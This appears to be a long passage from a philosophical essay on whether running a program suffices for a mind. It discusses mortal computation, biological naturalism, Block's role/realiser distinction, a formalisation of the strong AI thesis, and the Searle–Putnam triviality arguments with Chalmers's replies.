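If the brain's levels of organization cannot be separated, as this view holds, that is a problem for Marr and Pylyshyn, who both wanted to describe the mind's algorithm separately from the tissue that carries it out. It is much less of a problem for Chalmers, whose program can include ion channels, cells and circuits together, with rules for how each affects the others. Such a program would be enormous, but a description that covers every level at once can still leave out what the brain is made of.

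He can treat metabolism in the same way. The program could give each simulated cell an energy supply and make the cell fire less when the supply runs low. The computer itself wouldn't be short of energy, but Milinkovic and Aru's reasons for thinking that energy matters all concern its effects on what the brain does, and a program can include those effects. This reply is fair because it accepts their own account of why metabolism matters.

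Milinkovic and Aru conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". This is hard to reconcile with their statement that they are not arguing for "biology or nothing". They allow that a new material could support the right sort of computation if it was hybrid, had inseparable levels and depended on energy in a similar way to the brain. But if an artificial machine could meet those conditions as well as a brain, the conditions don't require brain tissue. John Marshall made much the same point to Searle in 1980. Milinkovic and Aru have therefore described the computation in terms that aren't tied to one material, and their main objection to strong AI is about digital computers, which engineers design so that the software doesn't depend on the details of the hardware.

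Engineers have built artificial neurons that have no metabolism but imitate real neurons through physical processes, not just calculations. *Duplicating the Brain* describes an analogue circuit that Mahowald and Douglas presented in 1991. The circuit works through continuously varying physical quantities and responds to an electric current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. More recently, USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* reported on an artificial neuron that produces its electrical pulse by moving silver ions, where a real neuron uses ions such as potassium and sodium.

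Milinkovic and Aru think it is crucial that a digital computer only approximates the brain's results by working through a procedure, whereas in a brain the continuous processes themselves do the computing, in physical time. A computationalist who replies that the computer reproduces those processes is assuming that a digital model has the organisation it describes. This begs the question unless there is an independent account of what it takes to run a program.

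### Computation that dies with its hardware

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described "mortal computation", which can run on only one piece of hardware. A machine may learn a task by exploiting quirks in its own circuits that even its makers don't know about. The settings it learns will then be useless in any other machine, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal, because we can run another copy on another machine when a laptop breaks.

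Seth mentions a real case from the 1990s, in which Adrian Thompson used a procedure modelled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the configurations depended on where components lay in relation to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to overcome this dependence by evolving his chips in fridges set to different temperatures.

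Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, offers a proof that if consciousness is a computation at all, it must be a mortal one. Every ordinary processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of basic operations, and a program is a combination of them. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it is a combination of such reference operations, and mortal if it isn't. The proof goes roughly like this:

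1. Any system that carries out an immortal computation must be able to carry out its reference operations.
2. If computationalism about consciousness is true, there is some computation that every system capable of feeling pain can carry out.
3. Some animal can feel pain although nobody could program it, because it can't carry out the instruction set of any existing programming language.
4. If the computation for pain were a program, this animal would have to be able to carry out an instruction set, which it can't. So the computation for pain isn't a program.
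5. Programmers can write any Turing computation as a program. So the computation for pain isn't a Turing computation either, and must be mortal.

The problem with this proof is that it also applies to a desk lamp. A lamp with a push button implements an automaton with two internal states, which anyone could also write as a program for a laptop. By the first step, the lamp would then need to be able to carry out a laptop's instruction set, which it obviously can't. Kleiner could reply that a system can carry out a computation without being capable of the operations a programmer would use to write it, but then an animal could do so too, and the proof fails. Kleiner could instead reply that the lamp and the laptop carry out different computations, but then "computation" means something much more specific in the proof than it does in strong AI, which only requires a brain and a computer to share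 a pattern of states and rules.

Hinton's idea also doesn't fit the second step, in which all creatures that can feel pain share a computation. A computation they all share can't belong to a single piece of hardware, so it can be mortal only in Kleiner's sense that it isn't a combination of reference operations.

Kleiner considers two readings of mortal computation in a note. It could be an ordinary Turing computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know, or it could use properties of the hardware that go beyond Turing computation. The proof requires the second reading, because its assumptions make every Turing computation immortal. Whether brains do anything like that is an open question. If their quirks are merely unknown, someone could in principle measure them and include them in a program. Kleiner also admits that an ordinary computer might be able to realise a mortal computation,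 depending on details of the notion that nobody has worked out.

Seth instead argues from energy use that the brain's computations are mortal. Digital computers have to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1, which takes a lot of energy. Since brains use very little, he infers that they can't be running immortal computations. This is a good reason to think that evolution didn't build brains like laptops, but it doesn't show that one or more laptops couldn't do the same thing using more energy. Seth replies that a simulation of a mortal computation would be a different computation and might not match it exactly. But two computations can differ and still share whatever matters for a mind, and Seth hasn't shown that the differences between a brain and its simulation matter.

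### Only living systems

Seth holds a form of biological naturalism. Searle gave that name to his own view, but Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Seth doesn't think life has to be based on carbon.

Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects its guesses when they turn out wrong. According to this theory, what we see and hear is the brain's best guess. Some guesses are about the body, and their main purpose is to keep it in working order. Our blood pressure rises briefly when we stand up, for example, so that we don't faint. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation. The regulation extends even to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves. Because a cell makes itself, unlike a car factory, which only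 makes cars, Seth concludes that we can't separate what a cell is from what it does.

Commentators on Seth's article disagreed about his argument. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomed the biological approach but thought that relying so heavily on prediction was probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objected that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* went further, arguing that the unexpected abilities of some very simple systems make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious things could be made of.

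Kleiner's objection is serious. Seth may well be right that human experience is closely tied to staying alive, but it doesn't follow that all experience requires life. If a machine could predict its own condition, regulate itself and repair its parts, Seth would have to say either that it was alive or that it lacked some further feature of living things. Eric Schwitzgebel similarly complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. Searle's critics made the same complaint about his appeal to the brain's causal powers.

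A computationalist might say that we could simulate the metabolism too. Seth answers, as Searle did, that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* makes the familiar reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth would agree, because he says that simulating a computation produces a real computation. So the dispute is again about whether consciousness is like adding or like rain, and appealing to the simulation's accuracy begs the question. But as *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out, the physical difference between a simulated metabolism and a real one doesn't by itself show that consciousness requires biology.

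Seth is more willing to attribute intelligence to a program, because he thinks intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. An accurate enough simulation of intelligence may therefore be intelligent, as when a computer plays chess. If he is right, a program might be sufficient for the sort of intelligent action that interested Newell and Simon without being sufficient for any experience.

Seth also suggests how evidence could bear on part of the dispute. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics because they can predict how a bridge will behave from facts about its girders and loads. Researchers can test whether a complex system is similar by checking whether information about its smallest parts improves predictions about its large-scale behaviour. This information doesn't help with a properly working computer, because engineers design computers that way, but Seth suspects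 that it often does with brains. If so, a sufficient program may have to include more of the brain's fine detail, perhaps including its neurons, but this wouldn't show that the detail has to be alive.

### Roles and realisers

Block, who devised the conversation machine and the nation of China example, published an opinion piece in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2025 called *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* He argued that computationalists are too quick to assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, because the biological mechanisms that carry them out might also matter. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places him among the philosophers who think that consciousness may depend on "subcomputational" mechanisms, which lie below the level of the computation.

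Block's argument depends on the difference between a role and its realiser. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck. Its realiser is the structure that makes the object break, which differs between a wine glass and a dry biscuit. Computationalists identify a conscious state with the role. Block argues that the state might depend on the realiser, in which case a computer could have all the right roles and no experiences.

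Block's objection differs from Cao's. She thinks that hardly anything except a brain could play the brain's roles, whereas his worry remains even if silicon could play all of them. The standard computationalist reply is that we need to reproduce only what a biological mechanism contributes to a pattern of causes. That reply fails against Block because it presupposes that reproducing the role with a new realiser is enough, which is what he questions.

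The replacement argument doesn't obviously escape this difficulty either. Seth reports that in 2019 Block accused it of begging the question, as Harnad had earlier. Like van Heuveln and colleagues, Seth adds that a person's experience could change without the person noticing.

Chalmers can still rely on the case of Joe, which doesn't assume his conclusion. It requires only the premise that an attentive and rational person can't be completely wrong about what he is experiencing now. Block can reject the premise, but he would need to explain why Joe is so wrong about his experience while his reasoning stays intact. His case would also be stronger if he could say which biological mechanisms matter and why others don't.

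If Cao is right, however, Joe could not exist, because no chip could take over all of a neuron's roles. There would then be no silicon duplicates for Block and Chalmers to disagree about. Cao remarks that a functionalist and an identity theorist might agree about every system that actually exists and differ only in their reasons.

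## In which sense, if any, the thesis becomes empty

Whether the strong AI thesis becomes empty depends on how exactly it is stated and on which of several complaints people mean by "empty." If hardly anything except a brain could do what a brain does, as Cao suspects, the thesis may seem to be just a roundabout way of saying that brains have minds.

### The thesis in symbols

The sufficiency claim says that there is a program M such that, for every system x, if x implements M, then x has a mind. In logical notation:

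∃M ∀x (x implements M → x has a mind)

Logicians call a claim vacuously true when it is true only because nothing falls under it. "All unicorns are white" and "all unicorns are black" are both true in this way, and so is the formula above. Suppose someone writes a short sorting program and throws it away before anyone runs it, and no system ever implements it. It is then vacuously true that every system that implements the program has a mind. The program therefore meets the formula's requirement, but we have learned nothing about minds.

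The formula needs two repairs. First, x has to range over every system that the laws of nature allow, not just those that exist, which is how Chalmers understands his own version. The napkin program then fails the test, since a laptop could run it without having a mind. Second, at least one possible system must be able to run M. Otherwise a defender could choose a lookup table with more entries than the universe has atoms and truthfully say that everything that could run it would have a mind, since nothing could run it.

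The repaired thesis is that there is a program M such that some physically possible system implements M, and every physically possible system that implements M has a mind. If only a brain-level program will do, the brain it was copied from implements it, so the thesis is not vacuously true. This assumes that brains have a program at all, which some possible discoveries would rule out.

Under the repaired formula, Searle has to show that every program that anything could run has a mindless realiser, whereas his opponents need only one program that has none. Hauser notes that Searle explained his conclusion in 1989 as "It is possible that (program and not mind)", which is a claim of this kind.

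### Four descriptions of one circuit

The circuit of three units, A, B and C, that illustrated Chalmers's automata also shows how grain affects the thesis. Suppose that the units are nerve cells in a living animal and, unrealistically, that these three cells are enough to give it a mind. Searle and his opponents would agree that the living circuit has a mind but disagree about what else has one.

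The coarsest description covers only inputs and outputs. C fires at a step if and only if signals came in at each of the two previous steps.

A threshold description also includes the three units and their connections. Unit A fires after a signal from outside, B fires after one pulse from A, and C fires only after pulses from A and B at the same step.

A timing description replaces the steps with milliseconds. A fires 5 milliseconds after a signal arrives, and B fires 5 milliseconds after A. C fires 5 milliseconds after A and B if they fire within 1 millisecond of each other. If signals arrive at 0 and 5 milliseconds, A fires at 5 and 10, B fires at 10 and 15, and C fires at 15. If the second signal arrives at 7 milliseconds instead, A fires at 5 and 12, B fires at 10 and 17, and C does not fire because A and B never fire within 1 millisecond of each other.

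Finally, a chemical description covers what the units are and how they work. For example, sodium ions enter each cell through protein channels, and potassium ions leave.

| Description | Systems that fit it | Is it a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Three nerve cells; three chips; three people with telephones; a dial with eight positions; a clerk who looks up the last two signals in a table | Yes, a very coarse one |
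| Threshold units | Three nerve cells; three chips; three people with telephones | Yes |
| Spike timing | Three nerve cells; three chips that fire on schedule | Yes |
| Ions and proteins | Three nerve cells, whether they grew in an animal or somebody assembled them | No |

The dial drops out at the second row because it has no separate parts that act on one another. The people with telephones drop out at the third because nobody can take a call and make another in 5 milliseconds. (Someone might object that a program fixes the order of events and not how long they take. Chalmers considers descriptions in which time runs continuously, and he thinks it is largely a question of terminology whether they count as computational.)

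The chemical description fails to be a program because it names a material, not because it is detailed. If we replaced "sodium ion" with "item of type 1" and "protein channel" with "gate", and kept every rule about how items and gates affect one another, the result would be just as detailed, but it would be a program, and something other than a cell might run it.

### The finer the program, the weaker the claim

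The derivation below is original, but it uses Chalmers's point that any system running a complicated computation is also running many simpler ones. Here, a program *suffices* if every physically possible system that implements it has a mind.

1. Suppose that program M1 suffices.
2. Suppose also that every possible realiser of a second program, M2, is a realiser of M1.
3. Take any system that implements M2. By step 2, it also implements M1.
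4. By step 1, it has a mind.
5. The same goes for every other realiser of M2, so M2 suffices.

For the three-unit circuit, M1 could be the threshold description and M2 the timing description. If everything that fits the threshold description has a mind, so does everything that fits the timing description, because any system that fits the timing description also fits the threshold description. The reverse doesn't follow, because the chips might have a mind even if the people with telephones, considered as a single system, do not.

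If any coarser program that the brain runs suffices, a brain-level program does too. The claim that a brain-level program suffices is therefore the weakest form of the strong AI thesis, and people who retreat to it have the easiest position to defend. The more ambitious forms imply it, but it doesn't imply them.

If a brain-level program does not suffice, no coarser program that the brain runs suffices either. Searle called the brain simulator reply an odd one for a supporter of AI to make, but it was the reply he most needed to answer, because a successful argument against the brain-level program would also rule out any algorithm that Pylyshyn might discover in people's heads. Showing that Schank's program for understanding stories does not suffice would not show the same of the brain-level program.

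The result covers only programs that brains run. Hauser points out that a petrol engine's power depends on the size of its cylinders, but an electric motor produces horsepower without any. Similarly, a machine might have a mind because it runs a program that no brain has ever run. Anyone who assumes that only a copy of a brain would be sufficient has ruled this out in advance.

*Weak Strong AI* offers another way to make strong AI easier to defend. It builds on Margaret Boden's reply to Searle that there is some understanding in the Chinese room, such as the understanding of English needed to read the rules. It argues that Searle's thought experiment cannot refute the claim that a computer can achieve some cases of understanding. This weakens the "then" part of the thesis, because some understanding is less than a whole mind. Requiring the program to copy a brain leaves that part unchanged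 and makes the "if" part more demanding.

Even the brain-level claim is stronger than the claim that a physical duplicate of a brain has a mind. A duplicate would run the same program as the original, so the brain-level claim implies that it has a mind. But someone who grants minds to duplicates can refuse them to everything else. For the circuit, the order is:

inputs and outputs suffice ⇒ threshold units suffice ⇒ spike timing suffices ⇒ a physical duplicate has a mind

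Each claim implies the ones to its right. Searle accepts the claim at the far right and rejects the other three.

### Whether both sides already accept it

The thesis would be trivially true only if it followed from two claims that Searle and Chalmers both accept, that brains produce minds and that duplicating all the causes duplicates the effects. These claims imply that a physical duplicate of a brain has a mind, but they imply nothing about chips that fire on the same schedule as neurons. Searle can accept both claims and deny the thesis without contradicting himself, so the thesis is not trivially true.

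The thesis can still look trivial. In *[Link] Chalmers on Computation*, an online discussion of Chalmers's paper, one reader had difficulty seeing how it said more than that the mind is a physical process. But Searle agrees that the mind is a physical process and still rejects Chalmers's conclusion.

### Whether anything could show that it is false

Searle complained that nobody could test strong AI as redefined in the many mansions reply. Chalmers, however, ends his paper by listing three possible discoveries that would refute his own version, all of which he considers unlikely.

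One is that the fundamental laws of physics are non-computable and that this affects how we think. A process is non-computable if no step-by-step procedure could work out what it will do, however long the procedure ran. In 1989 the physicist Roger Penrose speculated that quantum gravity has non-computable effects and that they may play a part in thought. Chalmers replied that Penrose offered no arguments for this and that current physics contains no evidence of it. Non-computable physics would refute Chalmers only if it affected how we think.

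Another is that our mental abilities depend on quantities with infinite precision. Suppose the first decimal digit of a fixed voltage in unit C determined how C responded to the first pair of signals, the second digit determined its response to the second pair, and so on forever. No finite list of values for C could then describe what C does. Chalmers doubts that anything in a brain works like this, because brains are too noisy.

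The last is that thought depends on a non-physical substance whose workings are not computable. Its workings must be non-computable because a soul that followed computable rules would be compatible with the idea that the mind runs a program.

So minimal computationalism is falsifiable. But all three discoveries would count against the idea that a program can capture what a brain does. None of them would show whether running such a program is enough for a mind, because a silicon copy would behave just like the original even if it had no mind.

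It would be just as hard to show that a machine lacked a mind if it talked like a person but ran a program less detailed than a copy of the brain. Searle's own view that a different chemistry might produce a mind faces the same difficulty, since he doesn't explain how an experiment would settle whether it did.

Retreating to a brain-level program does make the thesis somewhat harder to refute, though not impossible. Suppose someone claims that a certain coarse program suffices for consciousness. Doctors could refute this by finding a patient who has permanently lost consciousness but whose brain still runs that program in its undamaged parts. No such patient could refute the same claim about a brain-level program, because the damage that took away her consciousness would also have changed the program. In general, any counterexample to a finer program is also a counterexample to the coarser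 programs it includes, and the coarser programs may have further counterexamples.

### Whether defenders have changed the definition

A defender of the brain-level program keeps the original definition of strong AI, whereas supporters of the many mansions reply redefined it. Searle wrote in 1980 that his arguments would apply to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena", which includes a simulation of a person's neurons.

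According to Hauser, it was Searle who kept changing the definition. Hauser thinks that Searle used the name "strong AI" for several claims that need separate arguments:

- *Possible AI* is the claim that computers can think or someday will.
- *Actual AI* is the claim that some computers already think.
- *Essential AI* is the claim that thinking is the same thing as running the right sort of program, so that whatever runs one thinks and whatever thinks is running one.
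- *Cognitivism* is the claim that programs explain human thought.

Hauser argues that the Chinese room is at best an argument against Essential AI, and that the shared name makes it easy to think the argument also counts against Possible AI and Actual AI. In his example, beheading is enough to kill someone in practice, although surviving it is logically possible. Computation might likewise be enough for thought in practice, even if the two are different things.

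These claims fare very differently from one another if only a brain-level program is sufficient. Possible AI survives if some computer could run a copy of a human brain. Actual AI loses most of its support, since nobody has such a copy running, but that doesn't make it empty. (Hauser would reject the premise, because he thinks even pocket calculators have a few mental properties.) Cognitivism, the claim about explanation, fares badly, as the case of Zhang and Li showed.

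Essential AI comes closest to being empty. Zhang and Li have different brain-level programs, so having a mind can't be the same thing as running Zhang's. At most, it could be running one of a very long list of programs. If nobody can say what puts a program on the list except that it belongs to a brain with a mind, the claim is circular, because it then means only that to have a mind is to run one of the programs that things with minds run.

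The sufficiency claim doesn't have this problem, because it requires only one sufficient program. Zhang's program would satisfy it, even if nobody can say what that program has in common with anyone else's.

Searle's remark about the "whole idea of strong AI" concerns yet another claim, about how we can study the mind. Anyone who concludes from it that the sufficiency claim is empty is switching between claims in the way Hauser complains about.

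### Whether it would be of any use

A thesis can be true and open to dispute but still useless. In chess, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw, but this doesn't help anyone during a game, because nobody knows which is the case. The brain-level claim would similarly disappoint a programmer in 1980 who hoped to discover how people understand stories without learning neurophysiology. Searle is right about that, and the charge is fair if "empty" means only this.

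The thesis would still matter to other people. If surgeons offered to replace a patient's dying neurons with chips, the patient would badly want to know whether the person who woke up would feel anything. Anyone about to switch off a running copy of a brain would want to know the same about the copy.

### When only brains can run the program

The class of realisers can shrink to only brains in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

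One way to make the thesis empty is to include the material in the description, as the chemical description of the circuit does. Only cells with the right ions and proteins fit such a description. The claim that everything that fits it has a mind is then no longer about a program, and it is trivially true because it means only that duplicates of the living circuit have minds.

The thesis could also end up covering only brains because of physical facts. Cells are not part of the timing description, but they might be the only material that can fire on schedule, and so the only one that can realise it. Cao expects this to be true of the human brain. The thesis would still be about a program, and whether it covers anything besides brains would depend on what other materials can do, which we can't learn from the meaning of the word "program".

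The thesis is contingent in this situation, because its truth depends on how the world happens to be. If the laws of nature allow only brains to run the brain-level program, then anything that could run it is a brain, and both sides agree that these brains have minds. The repaired thesis is therefore true, and Searle has to accept it, even if nobody has shown that organisation matters more than biochemistry. The two would always occur together, as hearts and kidneys do in healthy mammals.

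The sufficiency claim comes closest to being empty in this case. It would rest on a discovery about materials that nobody has yet made, so it would not be trivially true. But after that discovery, we would learn nothing more from the claim about which systems have minds.

Even if only brains could run the program, Searle and Chalmers could still disagree about why brains have minds. Chalmers claims that a brain has a mind because of a computation it implements. This goes beyond the repaired thesis, and Searle could still deny it. But they could not test their disagreement, because no physically possible system would have a brain's organisation without its biochemistry.

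Even one system that runs the program but is made of something other than brain tissue would revive the original dispute. If three chips can fire on schedule, a defender of the timing description has to say that they have a mind, and Searle will say that running the program is no reason to think so.

### The dilemma again

The circuit is also relevant to Searle's dilemma. He argues that strong AI is false if water pipes can run the program, and undeniable if the program includes the brain's causal powers.

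The chemical description of the circuit belongs on the second side of the dilemma. The threshold description belongs on the first, since a man could work three valves by hand in the right order. The timing description fits neither side, because it is purely formal but no man turning valves by hand could keep to its schedule.

So Searle's dilemma leaves out the possibility of a formal program that water pipes can't run. He wrote in 1980 that we can "always put the same formal model in a different realization" that obviously lacks the brain's causal powers. This seems true of a program like Schank's. But Searle (1990) required that the substance be "able to carry the program", and water pipes may not meet that condition for a program that specifies the timing of every neuron in a brain, as Cao's argument suggests.

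Hauser raises a similar doubt about the Chinese room. He thinks a person working through the program on paper would be far too slow for a real conversation. Someone who had memorised it would be faster, but would almost certainly make mistakes that ruined the output.

Searle could reply in two ways. The first is to say that it doesn't matter whether the pipes are physically possible. Hauser agrees that this is a good answer if strong AI is a claim about every conceivable world, as Melnyk takes it to be, but it fails against Chalmers, whose claim covers only what the laws of nature allow.

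Searle could also replace the pipes with something faster, such as chips, but his example would then be much less convincing. It is easy to believe that a man and some plumbing don't understand Chinese, but much less obvious that the same is true of chips that match a Chinese speaker's brain millisecond for millisecond. Searle would have to fall back on his general argument that syntax is not enough for meaning.

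Chalmers doesn't need this way out, because he is willing to say that the pipes understand. It will appeal more to defenders who agree with Searle that the pipes don't understand, but each requirement they add to exclude a strange realiser may also exclude ordinary ones. If only brains are left, the thesis will avoid counterexamples only because it no longer applies to anything Searle thinks is mindless. These defenders need a program that is fine enough to exclude the pipes but coarse enough for something other than a brain to run.

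## What must be true of a system for it to run a program

Whether pipes, chips or brains can run a given program depends partly on what counts as running it. Chalmers says that a system's pattern of cause and effect must mirror the program's formal structure. On a looser account, almost any object runs almost any program, which would defeat both defences of strong AI. If the account is too strict, only brains may be able to run the program.

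### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. He thought that some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same formal structure as WordStar. He added that if the wall was big enough, it was running every program, including any program that a brain runs.

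Searle traced this result to the way we define computers. In his view, a computer only needs states that we can treat as 0s and 1s, and we can treat the states of anything in that way. A carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but we define it by its physical effects. He thought this difference explains why Pylyshyn could write that a group of trained pigeons could carry out a computation by pecking, while nobody suggests making a carburettor out of pigeons.

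Searle didn't identify the WordStar pattern in his wall, and a sceptic could fairly ask him to. *Three challenges to Chalmers on computational implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) explains that Putnam had already published an argument in 1988 that meets this demand by giving a method for finding the right pattern in almost any object.

### Putnam's rock

The recipe is easiest to follow with a simple machine. Alan Turing described a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless somebody applies a brake. A lamp comes on in one of the wheel's three positions. In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop uses this wheel in his version of Putnam's argument. The wheel's program has three states, A, B and C. With the brake off, A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. With the brake on, the state stays the same.

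Suppose nobody touches the brake for six seconds, so the wheel goes through A, B, C, A, B, C. Now consider a rock over the same six seconds. Putnam argued that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can therefore collect all the total states that the rock passes through during the first second and call this collection r1. We do the same for each of the other seconds, up to r6, and no state will belong to two collections. Then we define three broader states, a, b and c:

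- The rock is in state a whenever it is in r1 or r4.
- The rock is in state b whenever it is in r2 or r5.
- The rock is in state c whenever it is in r3 or r6.

The rock now goes through a, b, c, a, b, c. If we pair a with A, b with B and c with C, the rock matches the wheel's program for all six seconds. Putnam concluded that the rock runs the program. The same method works for any object that never repeats a state and any automaton without inputs, for a run of any length. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that an object runs the program if it has the right inputs and outputs.

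Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sees no objective way to separate natural groupings of physical states from unnatural ones, so he doesn't rely on the objection that "r1 or r4" isn't a real physical state. Sprevak points out that ordinary computers need such groupings too, since a single state of a PC may cover different electrical signals in different components.

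### If everything runs every program

If every object runs every program, then every rock runs the program that is supposed to be enough for a mind, and so has a mind. Anyone who finds that incredible has to give up the claim that running the program is enough. In *On Implementing a Computation*, Chalmers agrees that if Searle were right about his wall, either a strong form of panpsychism (the view that everything has a mind) would be true, or no computation would be enough for a mind.

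Requiring the program to copy a human brain wouldn't limit which systems run it, because Putnam's recipe works as well for an enormous automaton as for a wheel. Everything would run the program, so strong AI would amount to the claim that everything has a mind. The thesis would be empty because the reference to programs would add nothing, but it wouldn't be vacuously true, since there would be systems that run the program. The explanation claim would have a similar problem because, as Sprevak notes, we couldn't explain what is distinctive about our minds by citing a program that brick walls also run.

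### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a single run of the program. If somebody had applied the brake when the wheel was in state C, the wheel would have stayed there, but nothing about the rock corresponds to this. Even without the brake, the match is an accident, because if the air had been slightly warmer, the rock might have entered total states that belong to none of the six collections. The rock therefore lacks the reliable transitions that Chalmers's definition requires. A videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence, but it could never have gone differently.

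Chalmers himself then showed that this did not settle the matter, although according to Sprevak many philosophers had thought it did. He repaired Putnam's argument by supposing that the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. If we group the clock's states instead of the rock's, the transitions become reliable.

Suppose that the rock also contains a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has, as a mark on a rock's surface does. The dial lets us account for states that the run never reached. Imagine that the program has a fourth such state, D, which leads to A. When the dial is at its second setting, we can count the clock's first state as D and its next state as A. Then if the rock had been in D, it would have gone to A. Chalmers proves that anything with a clock and a dial runs every automaton without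 inputs. Sprevak remarks that putting a wristwatch inside an object would be enough.

The brake is more of a problem, because it has no effect on a clock. But we can extend the recipe again if an object gives the right outputs and keeps a record of its inputs. Each possible record is a different physical state, so we can pair it with the state the program would reach after those inputs.

Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it counts by this standard as running the second machine's program. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata whose states are single labels. If minds were automata of this kind, he says, functionalism would almost reduce to the view that only behaviour matters. Block's conversation machine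 might then count as running the same program as a person.

### Matching part with part

Chalmers concludes that an automaton with single-label states is the wrong kind of program to describe a mind. With a combinatorial-state automaton, such as the circuit of three units, we have to label each part's states separately, instead of labeling the object's total states however we like. The labels also have to fit the program's rules for every combination of states, including combinations that never occur.

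Chalmers estimates how demanding this is. A program with 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible values, has 10^1000 possible total states, and for each of them the rules specify one of 10^1000 possible successors. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies all these rules at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). For the three-unit circuit with no incoming signals, the same calculation gives 8 total states with 8 possible successors each, and a chance of one in 8^8, or about one in 17 million.

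These odds are less decisive than they look, because they apply to one particular way of labelling an object's states, and Putnam and Searle claim only that some labelling will work. An automaton with 10^1000 single-label states would have just as many rules, so the odds against an arbitrary match would be just as long. Yet a clock and a dial with enough states would satisfy every rule, because Putnam's recipe chooses the labels to fit. So the requirement to match part with part excludes the wall, and without that requirement the number of rules wouldn't exclude it. Chalmers also admits that nobody can strictly prove that the wall doesn't run every program, since each proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure. He thinks that anyone who believes this would need a remarkably strong argument.

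Chalmers's 1996 paper gives a better reason for excluding the wall. For an object to pass as running an automaton with several parts when it isn't, each part of the object would have to carry a record of what all the parts had been doing. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long, and the object would soon be larger than the known universe.

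Probably no physically possible object could count as running the program in this way. That is enough for the strong AI thesis if the thesis covers only systems that the laws of nature allow. But Chalmers is still troubled that an impossibly large object would count as running the program, and he leaves open what such an object lacks.

### What keeps the parts separate

Sprevak denies that automata with parts escape Putnam's recipe, because they are easy to translate into automata with single-label states. Blocking the recipe therefore depends heavily on what makes an object's parts separate. Chalmers agrees that the recipe would work again without a condition like his, which requires each part to occupy its own region of space.

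Chalmers suspects that the condition that rules out rocks is too strict, because it may also rule out some ordinary computers. A computer with virtual memory may keep a stored value in different places at different times, depending on where there is free space. Chalmers suggests that such a computer might directly run a more complicated program, mathematically related to the one we had in mind, but he doesn't work this out.

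Searle had a different reason for doubting that a stricter definition would help. He granted in his 1990 address that a definition mentioning causes could probably rule out his example of a wall running WordStar. But he thought that physics isn't enough for syntax, because nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one. He presented this as a separate argument from the Chinese room, which was meant to show that syntax isn't enough for meaning.

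Chalmers replies that we choose which of an object's many programs to talk about, but not which programs it runs. This seems right. Calling five volts "1" is a convention, but which voltages cause which doesn't depend on convention. Searle might say that a pattern of causes isn't syntax, but then his argument that syntax isn't enough for meaning would no longer obviously apply to strong AI as Chalmers defends it.

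### Instructions that nobody uses

Bishop raises a harder problem, which is whether experience could depend on what would have happened if the inputs had been different. He imagines a robot at a basketball game whose program supposedly gives it an experience of the players' red uniforms. We know in advance exactly what inputs the robot will receive. We delete the program's unused branches one by one until the program can go through only one sequence of states, like Turing's wheel without a brake. The robot behaves just as it would have with the full program.

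If the robot's experience faded during this process, it faded because we removed instructions that were never going to do anything. Bishop finds this as implausible as Chalmers finds the fading of Joe's experience. But if the stripped-down robot has experiences because it goes through a certain sequence of states, then a simple counter, or nearly anything else, has the same experiences when we label its states to match. Bishop also published this reply to Chalmers under the title *Counterfactuals cannot count*.

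According to Bishop, Chalmers objected in discussion that the stripped-down robot is insensitive to its inputs and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that a robot whose stored camera image has jammed on red is insensitive too, yet its experience of red would presumably continue. This answer isn't convincing, because the jammed robot's program would still respond differently if the stored image changed, and Chalmers had already said something similar about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. The deletion of unused instructions is harder for Chalmers to answer. He can say that running a program consists partly in what the system would have done in other circumstances, but that doesn't explain why unused instructions should make any difference to how something feels.

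Even so, Bishop needs another step to extend his argument from the robot to the rock. The stripped-down robot may still have many parts that act on one another during the run, whereas a counter need not. Someone could agree that unused instructions don't matter but insist that the interaction between parts does. They would then have to say which interactions took place without mentioning what would have happened otherwise. That is difficult because we often distinguish causes from coincidences by asking what would have happened otherwise.

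### Accepting that the bucket runs the program

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, keeps the loose account of running a program and gives up the sufficiency claim. He accepts that a bucket of water runs the same program as a human mind, and answers anyone who finds this absurd with "Yes, and so what?" On his view, a program is a mathematical description that helps scientists predict and explain what a brain does, and a bucket does nothing intelligent that would need such an explanation.

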